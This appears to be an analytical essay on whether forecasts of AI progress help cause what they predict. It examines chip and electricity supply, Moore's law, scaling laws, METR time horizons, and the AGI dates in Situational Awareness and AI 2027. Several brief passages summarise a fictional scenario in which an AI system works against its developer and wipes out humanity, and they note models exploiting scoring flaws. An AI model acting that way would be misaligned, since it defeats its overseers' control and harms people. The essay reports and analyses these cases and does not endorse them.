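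Epoch concluded that the computing power used to train AI models could keep growing. By 2030, a developer could train a model with about 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That jump would be similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. According to The Decoder's report on the study, electricity and chips were the tightest constraints. By 2030, a training run could probably draw on 1 to 5 gigawatts at a single site, or 2 to 45 gigawatts if spread over several regions. Epoch expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit chip production.

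*Power demands of frontier AI training*, a later piece by Epoch AI with the Electric Power Research Institute, estimates the capacity of all AI data centres in the United States at 5 gigawatts, with the electricity split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. At the upper end of the single-site range, one training site in 2030 might use as much power as all of those data centres did at the time of that estimate.

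Two years on, the chip constraints look much as Epoch described them. Packaging still limits TSMC's customers, and memory makers can charge unusually high prices. The 3-nanometre wafers have since become scarce too. Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, updated in November 2026. The 2024 study's fourfold growth was faster, but it covered only the largest training runs. Developers can make the largest run grow faster than total capacity by running it for longer or giving it a bigger share of their chips, but not indefinitely. The limit on total capacity therefore matters more with each year that the two rates differ.

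The evidence on electricity is mixed. Analysts asked TSMC in January, July and October whether a lack of power would leave its chips in storage. The company now sends its own staff to check the construction and power supply of American data centres, and 张 reports that they found the cloud companies well prepared. TSMC has good reason to reassure its shareholders, but it also needs an accurate answer, since it would bear much of the cost of building plants for chips that nobody could plug in. Long waits for transformers and transmission lines haven't stopped the growth so far, but they may matter more towards 2030, when the sites with spare connections are gone.

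Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* again concludes that growth will probably continue to 2030. It still lists shortages of chips and energy among the most credible reasons why growth might not continue. It also lists investor sentiment and tight regulation, which depend directly on what investors and governments believe about AI. The 2024 study assessed what was technically feasible. A forecast of what will actually happen must also predict whether people will keep paying for that growth, and the forecast itself can influence that decision even where it doesn't affect the engineering.

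### Chipmakers build to forecasts

If chip capacity five years ahead depends on today's investment, and chipmakers set that investment by forecasting demand, then long-range forecasts of supply strongly affect the supply they predict. This is the more serious objection to treating hardware as independent of the forecasts' readers, and the companies' own accounts support it.

TSMC spent $29.8 billion on plant and equipment in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52–56 billion that year, and in July it raised the plan to $60–64 billion. The company cited customer demand, including the new market for AI agents, and said it plans capacity with those customers and with the cloud companies that buy from them. Chip designers now approach it at least two to three years before they need the chips. When TSMC raises its spending, it needs more machines, so ASML's forecast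 rises too. ASML then has to commit money and staff before the machines are due, and Nordqvist points out that customers can still change their plans before delivery.

In January TSMC itself predicted that its revenue from AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, would grow at an annual rate in the mid to high 50s per cent from 2024 to 2029, or roughly nine- to tenfold over the five years. In July Wei said only that the outlook had become stronger. TSMC makes most of these chips and decides how many to produce, so it can do a good deal to bring its forecast about, though it still depends on customers to buy them.

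Financial analysts also put some pressure on TSMC. On the July call, an analyst from the bank UBS said it was essential for the company to show more determination to expand, and asked for three years of spending plans. TSMC declined to give a figure. By October, 张 reports, Goldman Sachs was forecasting that TSMC would spend $85 billion in 2027 and UBS was forecasting $90 billion, while the average among analysts surveyed by Bloomberg was $75 billion. Investors treat these estimates as a sign of how the whole chip industry is doing. TSMC's share price would probably fall if it announced much less than the average, so the forecasts have some influence on its decision. It is hard to say how much, because TSMC has disappointed analysts before when it thought they were wrong.

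TSMC checks what its customers say about demand. Asked in January whether AI demand was real, Wei admitted to being "very nervous", because a mistake with more than $50 billion would be a disaster for the company. Wei had spent three or four months asking cloud companies for evidence that AI helped their business and looking at their finances. In July Wei said customers' numbers need to be adjusted down because "all the truth together is not a truth". Each customer honestly reports an ambitious plan, but they can't all win the same market.

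This caution reduces the change in belief, the second of the four factors in an audience's contribution. A published forecast of AI progress mostly reaches TSMC indirectly, through the plans of a cloud company or its investors, which TSMC then discounts. The effect is still positive. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand remained large, and that Wei couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers were still raising their requests while TSMC expanded. By then the company had nearly 20 plants under construction.

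None of this evidence isolates the effect of published forecasts. Cloud companies see their own sales rising, and those sales would justify many of the orders even without any published AI forecasts. The same problem arises with the analyst who predicts chip output from orders. The company accounts clearly show that higher expected demand leads to more plants, but they don't show how much of this effect comes from forecasts. The slope for chip supply five years ahead is probably well above zero and below one. Chipmakers spend tens of billions of dollars in response to expected demand, but they discount it first, and much of that demand would exist anyway.

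### Speculative requests for electricity

Forecasts of electricity demand can overcount in a similar way, and utilities have had fewer ways to check. A developer planning one data centre may ask several utilities for a connection to see which can provide it soonest. If each utility counts every request it receives, the same data centre appears in several forecasts. Other developers request connections without having a customer or a site, hoping to sell their place in the queue.

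Suppose a developer plans one 1-gigawatt data centre and requests power for it from utilities in three states. The three utilities' forecasts then include a total of 3 gigawatts. If all three build to meet the request, 2 gigawatts of lines and power stations will have no customer, and households and other businesses may have to pay for them. As in the earlier example of idle capacity, the forecasts would greatly increase grid capacity but hardly change how much electricity data centres use.

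By late 2025, large customers, most of them data centres, had asked the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which runs most of the state's grid, to connect more than 200 gigawatts of demand, over twice the most the grid had ever met. Nobody involved expects all of it to be built, but planners have to estimate how much will be, and the power lines they approve now will last for decades.

Ohio provides a rough test of how firm data centres' requests for electricity are. AEP Ohio, a utility whose area includes Columbus, stopped accepting new data-centre requests in 2023, when about 30 gigawatts were waiting. In 2025 the state's regulator approved new terms under which large data centres must pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they sign up for, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. The queue then shrank to about 13 gigawatts, so more than half of the requested demand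 wasn't firm enough for developers to commit to paying for it. Some of the 17 gigawatts that disappeared may have been real projects that the terms made too expensive or that moved to another state, so the drop may overstate how much of the demand was purely speculative.

Records of grid connection requests go back further for power stations than for data centres. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only about a seventh of the generating capacity for which developers requested connections between 2000 and 2018 was operating by the end of 2023. Projects that withdraw also delay others, because the network operator must study each request and often redo the studies when a neighbouring project in the queue drops out. An inflated forecast can in this way delay the capacity needed to meet it, at least until the operator clears the queue.

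Over a longer period, overbuilding can make an exaggerated forecast partly true. A utility with an unused line and substation has a strong incentive to offer them quickly and cheaply, and data-centre developers go where they can connect soonest. The load may then arrive some years late, and from a different company than the one that made the request. Much of it would otherwise have gone to another region, so the effect is larger for one utility's area than for the whole country.

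## Capability trend lines used as targets

Readers often confuse two kinds of AI capability forecast. Some predict how capable a model will be if it is trained with a certain amount of computing power, and others predict how capable models will be by a certain date. Investors can do little to change the outcome of a forecast that is conditional on computing power, because their money mainly buys more of it and the forecast already specifies the amount. The outcome of a forecast for a date depends on whoever pays for the chips and the research.

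Suppose a model trained with 100 units of computing power can complete tasks that take a person 10 hours, and one trained with 400 units can complete 20-hour tasks. Publishing this relationship doesn't change it. But if an analyst forecasts that models will complete 20-hour tasks by 2031, investors who believe the forecast will pay for 400 units. If the analyst had forecast 10-hour tasks, the investors would have paid for only 100. Either forecast would come true because investors acted on it, as with Merton's bank. If the forecast were for an earlier date, limited supplies of chips and electricity would restrict how much investors could change the outcome.

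### Moore's law and the industry roadmaps

The best-known precedent is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip will double at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, published it in 1965 based on a graph with five points. He predicted a doubling every year until 1975, and that year he lengthened the interval to two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* calls the forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy that became one of the industry's driving principles. Moore came to a similar view, and Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him as saying that the law "almost drove" the industry instead of just recording its progress.

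A forecast could do this through an industry roadmap. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, chemicals, wafers and test equipment, and separate companies spend years developing each of them. A supplier that is ready two years early has no customers, and one that is two years late holds everybody up. Each supplier therefore wants to be ready when the rest are, which makes suppliers "trackers" in Palacio-Vera's sense. Many dates might suit them, and a published schedule lets them all plan for the same one. In the early 1990s, when the pace was becoming harder to sustain, the American industry wrote such a schedule, the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. An international version followed at the end of the decade. The roadmaps set out what each future generation required and which requirements nobody yet knew how to meet, so companies also knew which research was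 urgent.

Competition gave companies another reason to keep to the pace. The Computer History Museum (2015) describes Moore's law as a benchmark that companies felt they had to meet to stay ahead of rivals. The business scholar Ethan Mollick (2006) traces this pressure to the memory chips of around 1980. American companies were late with the 64K chip, partly because they were trying out techniques meant for the following generation. Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Mollick argues that such problems would previously have delayed the whole generation of chips. Now a latecomer had to compete with companies whose costs had already fallen as their output grew.

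But a company that loses its market by being late has reason to hurry even if nobody has heard of Moore's law. The timing also makes it less likely that the forecast strongly affected the pace. The number of components on a chip doubled fastest, about once a year, before the industry used the law for planning. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around his 1975 version. In that version he expected the yearly doubling to last until about 1980, but it ended almost at once because a new type of memory he had counted on proved too sensitive to natural background radiation. The density of ordinary memory chips then doubled about every 26 months until the mid-1990s.

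The law's early record also looks better than it was. Moore left the chips of 1965 to 1968 off his graph because none came close to the limit of what was possible. His colleague Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two widely read articles in 1977 without explaining the omission, and Mollick thinks these articles probably did much to establish the law's reputation. Companies may have trusted the trend partly because it falsely appeared regular.

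The forecast probably made progress steadier from the 1980s onwards and prevented some delays, but technology and costs mostly determined the pace. A target that was too low would probably have affected the pace more than one that was too high. A 1995 roadmap with a target of doubling every year would have failed, since nobody knew how to build the chips. A target of doubling every four years might have slowed the industry, because suppliers would have had less reason to be ready sooner.

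### Scaling laws and larger training runs

AI developers have a closer equivalent of an engineering rule in scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's error to its size and its training data. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes and found that error fell along a smooth curve as size, data and computing power increased. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the result in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using this formula:

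L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a short piece of text). N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

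Computing power is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed amount has to choose between a larger model and more data. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, and the formula gives it an error of 1.99. Its successor Chinchilla used about the same computing power but had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which lowers the error in the formula to 1.94. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on most tests of ability.

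Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional computing power into larger models, and for two years leading developers did roughly that. Many of their models were too large for the amount of training data, so they were less capable than they could have been with the same computing power. Even for a fixed amount of computing power, then, a forecast can somewhat change the outcome it predicts if its readers are the researchers who decide how to use that power. The effect was small, though, and one new paper was enough to correct the practice.

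Neither formula includes a date. If a developer divides computing power well between model size and data, a tenfold increase in computing power cuts the avoidable error, L − E, by about 30 per cent. Another 30 per cent cut requires another tenfold increase. Steady progress along the curve therefore requires spending to keep multiplying, unless better methods or cheaper chips make up the difference.

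Scaling laws made that spending easier to justify. OpenAI cited the smooth curves in 2020 when it introduced GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. In 2023 it reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A company that can do this knows roughly what error it will get before it commits most of the money. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources behind it, and that its value to society grows much faster. He wrote that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon.

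Scaling laws support only the claim about resources, and only partly, because they describe errors in predicting text, which are an imperfect guide to useful skills. The economic claim is a separate forecast. Still, the essay shows how a formula that hardly depends on investors can persuade them to pay for more computing power, so that models reach a given ability sooner.

### METR's time horizons

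The most widely shared trend line of AI ability over time comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model is likely to complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives each model six attempts at every task. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

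A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

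METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year, compared with slightly more than threefold at the original rate. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

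The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Human times are especially uncertain for long tasks because few people attempt them. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

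Equal steps on the graph may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results for 228 tasks and 26 models to relate the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who used the curve as a schedule would have asked much more of developers in some years than in others.

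### Whether developers and investors aim at the curve

People in the industry see the graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting it constantly, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter greatly. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that the whole tech world sometimes seemed to be waiting for the graph's next update. This is good evidence that the graph reaches people in the industry and some evidence that it changes what they believe, but it isn't evidence that a developer changed its research or an investor paid for a data centre because of it.

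Developers set dated capability goals. In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI was aiming for an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such goals can steer staff and money, as a chip roadmap did. But AI developers need a common schedule less, because one company can release a better model without waiting for its rivals. It does depend on suppliers for chips, but it orders them by number and date, regardless of its next model's time horizon.

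The numbers also fit poorly with the idea that developers are merely keeping to a published trend line. Doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025 would have given about 7 hours by November 2026. Public models reached nearly four times that, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. Doubling every four months, close to the pace since 2024, would have given 32 hours. Developers may have treated the line as a minimum to beat, but they had other reasons to improve their models quickly, such as demand from customers who pay for coding tools.

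AI may also be speeding up its own development. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If so, the capability trend line could steepen even if no one outside the company had read a forecast.

Forecasts with few readers are a useful comparison, because they can't have caused much of what they predicted. One example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions held up well, including AI agents and a largest training run of about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024, but that many of its political and cultural predictions failed. Few investors can have based their plans on one blog post, so the technical predictions didn't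 need its influence to come true. But investors may have held the same general view for their own reasons, and the post's success doesn't show that the predictions would have come true without that belief.

### Real progress and training towards the test

A developer can raise a model's score without improving the model as much at other work. METR keeps many of its tasks private and looks for runs in which a model exploited a flaw in the scoring, so memorising answers is unlikely to explain the trend. Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the result, as it can for METR's main tasks. Developers would train on checkable coding problems even if METR didn't exist, because customers pay for coding ability, but this training can still raise the score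 faster than general ability.

The results on new tasks suggest that much of the progress is real. Horizons kept growing after METR replaced the old test with longer and different problems, on which a model that had only learned the old test would do badly. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a similar pace, with a doubling time of 4.8 months on its own set of machine learning problems. METR has seen exponential growth in other domains too, though the horizons there differ greatly in length.

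Models do worse when success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, although Kinniment and colleagues find that they are improving on hard-to-score tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

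Data from inside AI companies show a much larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work with METR-style horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

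Differences between the tasks could produce a constant gap of this size even if developers don't train towards the test. METR's tasks have clear instructions and need no background knowledge, whereas a company's own work has many unstated requirements, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks. A widening gap would be better evidence that training favours checkable tasks, but four months at one company is too short a period to settle the question.

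The audience dependence of a capability forecast therefore differs between test scores and useful work. Developers can raise scores on checkable tasks within months by training for them, so a forecast of a benchmark score by a given date probably has a clearly positive slope even a year or two ahead. The slope for ability at ordinary work is probably small over that period. As with chip supply, it should be larger five years ahead, but the history of Moore's law suggests it stays well below one.

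## Dates for human-level AI in Situational Awareness and AI 2027

Two widely read texts gave 2027 as a likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional AI company, followed in April 2025. Critics say both are speeding up the race they describe. If so, the response function R has a positive slope, meaning that AGI arrives somewhat earlier if forecasters publish an earlier date.

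### What each text forecast

Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness* for governments and investors. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) compares its aim to that of the "Long Telegram", in which the diplomat George Kennan alerted American leaders to the Soviet threat. Aschenbrenner argued that AI models had improved steadily as developers used more computing power and data, and that if this continued, AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" (quoted in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*). AGI would then automate AI research and soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Free Press quotes less dramatic predictions from the essay, that machines would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and be smarter than "you or I" by the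 end of the decade.

The essay also made predictions about money and politics. In *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Varun (2026) quotes a New Yorker article by Stephen Witt that lists four things Aschenbrenner expected by 2027: spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget, Chinese spies would target AI companies, traditional software firms would struggle, and AI would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. Witt concluded in November 2026 that all four had happened. Of the four, investors who read the essay could most easily have helped the spending forecast come true.

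Aschenbrenner has hardly changed the date since. In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina's *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (2026).

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a story because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. Daniel Kokotajlo had also worked at OpenAI and had written *What 2026 Looks Like*, the 2021 blog post whose technical predictions held up well. The five authors drew on trends, comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises. In the story, a company called OpenBrain builds the world's biggest data centres in late 2025, with competitors three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains a model with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 200 times as many as GPT-4. Its AI systems do more and more of its research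 and overtake human researchers during 2027.

The story splits late that year, when OpenBrain finds signs that its best system is working against it. In the "race" ending, the company continues because a Chinese rival is close behind, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it switches to systems that people can monitor more easily, and humans stay in control, although very few of them hold power. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

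The title of AI 2027 misled some readers about the forecast date. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that they had considered 2027 the most likely single year, but that their medians were somewhat later. For example, if a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in each of 2029 and 2030, and spreads the rest over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2030. Also in November, Kokotajlo revised the forecast, writing on X that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that AGI would arrive around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

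### What happened after publication

The best-documented consequence of *Situational Awareness* is the hedge fund of the same name that Aschenbrenner launched alongside it. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. Graham Duncan, an experienced investor, told Goldman that he found the essay provocative, and he invested his own money. The fund had more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 and later grew to $45 billion. In July 2026 AI shares fell sharply, and the fund almost collapsed because Aschenbrenner had borrowed three to four dollars for each dollar of capital. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that it survived with about $10 billion. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund was up 88.5 per cent for the year through September,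 but AI shares fell again in October, so $10 billion is only a rough estimate of its present size.

The fund has probably done less to hasten AGI than its size suggests. It mainly traded shares on the stock market, including shares in the electricity suppliers and Bitcoin miners described in Goldman (2026), *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*. When a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the seller. The company benefits only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it easier to raise money. The fund's investment in Anthropic before the company went public may have helped more directly. But even the fund's whole $10 billion is about a sixth of what TSMC planned to spend on plant and equipment in 2026.

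For a few days in July, the fund instead drove down the shares of companies building AI hardware, although Aschenbrenner believed AI would progress rapidly. Rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and bet that it would have to sell. When its banks demanded more collateral, it sold shares to raise the cash, and each sale lowered prices further. Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run.

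Aschenbrenner's views also influenced other investors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, and AI shares fell because investors thought developers might need fewer chips. Goldman reports that a major technology fund kept its shares after one of its analysts said "Leopold says it's fine." If the story is accurate, it shows a reader acting on Aschenbrenner's judgement about one week's share prices, not about the date of AGI.

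There is less evidence about officials. Goldman writes that policymakers and national security officials circulated the essay, but she names none of them. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Nothing in that answer suggests that the scenario changed a decision.

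AI companies already expected human-level AI soon. In March 2025, a month before *AI 2027* appeared, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027, citing an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and a friend of Aschenbrenner's, told Goldman that *Situational Awareness* crystallised what many AI researchers had felt. An expert on AI governance was more critical, saying that Aschenbrenner had packaged the common wisdom of the leading laboratories. Any claim that either text made a company train a model sooner is conjecture.

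### The charge of causing a race

Saffron Huang, who works at Anthropic, objected that Kokotajlo and colleagues were making their scenario more likely even though they said they didn't want it. Huang complained that they made frightening outcomes seem unavoidable and buried critical assumptions and the points at which people could intervene. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which funds much work on AI risk, made a similar criticism of Aschenbrenner, telling Goldman that the story of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy."

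Situational Awareness and AI 2027 can speed up AI development only if people with the means to speed it up read them, expect AGI sooner as a result, and decide to hurry instead of slowing down. Readers who were already racing don't count, because the forecasts didn't change their decision.

**Readers come to expect AGI sooner.** This hardly applies to the AI companies. *AI 2027* opens by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted AGI within five years. Officials had more room to change their minds, but many haven't. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

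Readers who accept all of *AI 2027* have a strong reason not to race, since the winners also die in its race ending. But readers can accept the date and ignore the ending. If they think AGI is two years away and that China won't stop, they may conclude that the United States can't stop either, which is close to Vance's answer. The charge that forecasts encourage racing fits Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* better, because it openly called for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admired the essay but worried that people who want to accelerate at all costs would use it regardless of what Aschenbrenner believed.

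Yet the US was racing to lead in AI before either text appeared. According to Transformer, a national commission recommended in 2021 that the Pentagon increase its AI spending fivefold, and the government restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. The current administration's plan for "global dominance" makes sense even if AGI is decades away, because its advisers mostly want to sell American technology as widely as possible.

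*AI 2027* came out about two years before the events it describes. Data centres and chip plants take so long to build that most of the computing power new investors paid for would arrive too late for 2027. Companies can speed up within weeks by moving researchers to other projects or cutting testing, but they were already competing hard in 2024. The introduction to *Situational Awareness* described them scrambling for every available power contract and electrical transformer, and moving from plans for $10 billion computing clusters to plans for $100 billion ones.

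The charge that these forecasts change what they predict is therefore weak for AI companies, which needed no persuading. It is more plausible for governments, and more plausible for *Situational Awareness* than for *AI 2027*. It may also apply more to short timelines in general than to any one text, since several well-known forecasters named nearly the same year.

Kokotajlo and colleagues replied in advance that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for accuracy. That answers a charge about motives, but an honest forecast can still affect events, just as a depositor who honestly repeats a rumour still adds to the queue outside the bank. They also offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which is a better defence because a forecast has less influence when it has rivals. The two endings help too, because they make the final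 outcome depend on a choice. But both endings follow the same race up to late 2027, so Huang's objection is reasonable for the years before the split, when readers could still do most to avoid that race.

Some critics call a story that makes itself true a "hyperstition", and suggest that the audience may include AI models. Developers train models on internet text, which now includes *AI 2027*, and a model might learn from the scenario how a powerful AI behaves. This could make the scenario's race ending more likely without changing the date. If the effect exists, *AI 2027* probably adds little to it, because the training data also contains decades of science fiction about machines that turn on their makers.

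### Dates set by AI companies

A company that publishes a date for its own product is both the forecaster and the most important audience. Its forecast is partly a plan, because the company decides how many researchers to hire and how much computing power to buy.

| Source of the date | Published | Forecast or goal |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027 |
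| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with medians somewhat later |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, fully automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Aschenbrenner | November 2026 | Superintelligence in 2028 |

The definitions differ, so the years are only roughly comparable. The most detailed attempt at a definition is in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. Amodei had described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks for weeks, and available in millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. Redwood Research inferred that such systems could automate almost all AI research, most remote scientific work, and the vast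 majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI clearly can't do these things by the start of July 2027, Anthropic's prediction has failed.

Redwood Research put the chance of success at about 6 per cent. It also worked backwards from March 2027 to find what should happen on the way, assuming fairly smooth progress. By March 2026, AI would usually succeed at engineering tasks inside an AI company that take a person a day. By June it would usually succeed at tasks that take two weeks, and by September at tasks that take many months. By December it would automate research engineering almost completely.

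These milestones can be compared with METR's time horizons. Redwood Research suggests halving those horizons because work inside a company is harder than a benchmark. Public models reached up to 27 hours in November 2026, so the estimate for company work is about 13 hours, or less than two working days. That lies between the milestones for March and June, about half a year behind schedule. Unreleased models are probably further ahead. Redwood Research based its scepticism on a trend that pointed to 16 hours by the end of 2026, and progress has been faster than that. Models already meet one part of Amodei's description, since they prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove.

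An early date also helps a company raise money, recruit and win influence. Investors may fear missing a huge market, and researchers may want to join the company that builds human-level AI first. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in government funding. One official later decided the claim was a sales pitch.

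*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises of AGI keep attracting investment because they are vague and point to an indefinite future, so nobody can check them. Many statements about superintelligence fit that description, but Anthropic's gave a date less than two years ahead and enough detail for a critic to say when it would have failed. OpenAI's goals also have dates, but OpenAI has some freedom to decide what counts as an intern-level research assistant.

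Publishing a date for AGI causes only some of what a company does to meet it. Executives who privately expect AGI in 2027 will hire and build accordingly, whether or not they announce the year. The announcement adds only the effect on outsiders, such as investors who would otherwise have invested less.

Outsiders' forecasts vary more. Redwood Research thought that AI at least as capable as Anthropic's "powerful AI" would more likely than not arrive within ten years. A reply to Aschenbrenner in Lawfare, which covers national security law, cited a survey of AI researchers. They gave a 50 per cent chance that work like their own would be automated by 2060, but didn't give the same chance for all labour until the 2100s. Those dates look very late after the progress of the last two years. Still, outsiders can't make their dates come true, so their forecasts are less likely to be plans presented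 as predictions. They do have other incentives, since a striking date brings a forecaster attention.

### Opposite effects of a short timeline

If most forecasters moved their date for AGI from 2032 to 2027 and their readers believed them, investors would put in money sooner, and companies would hurry to keep up with each other. Safety researchers would drop projects that take ten years and work on methods that could be ready in two. Some politicians and scientists would ask for a slowdown.

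Investment makes AGI arrive sooner, and a slowdown delays it. Starting safety work earlier mainly affects how much harm AGI does. A forecast that prompts both investment and safety work can therefore help make its predicted date come true while reducing the harm it predicts.

In an invented example, investors and companies contribute +0.15 to the slope and governments −0.05, for a net slope of +0.1. Moving the forecast date five years earlier brings AGI forward by nine months through investment and delays it by three through regulation, so it arrives six months sooner. That is far too small a shift to make the forecast come true, but six months could matter a great deal to people who need the time to make AI safe.

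The reply in Lawfare argues that if AGI is a decade further off than 2027, governments don't need desperate measures to win a race and can spend the decade on safety research and on building trust between countries. A forecast that is too early could therefore lead governments to take unnecessary risks, and one that is too late could leave society unprepared. Redwood Research is sceptical of Anthropic's date, but thinks society is preparing far too little for AI that will probably arrive within ten years.

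So far the positive effects have probably been larger, because investors can act in days while legislators need years. But construction times keep the slope small for a date as near as 2027. It should be larger for dates in the 2030s, though a slope above 0.5 seems unlikely even then, because much of the investment comes from companies whose AI products already sell, and research can stall however much money it receives.

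### Loss of credibility when dates pass

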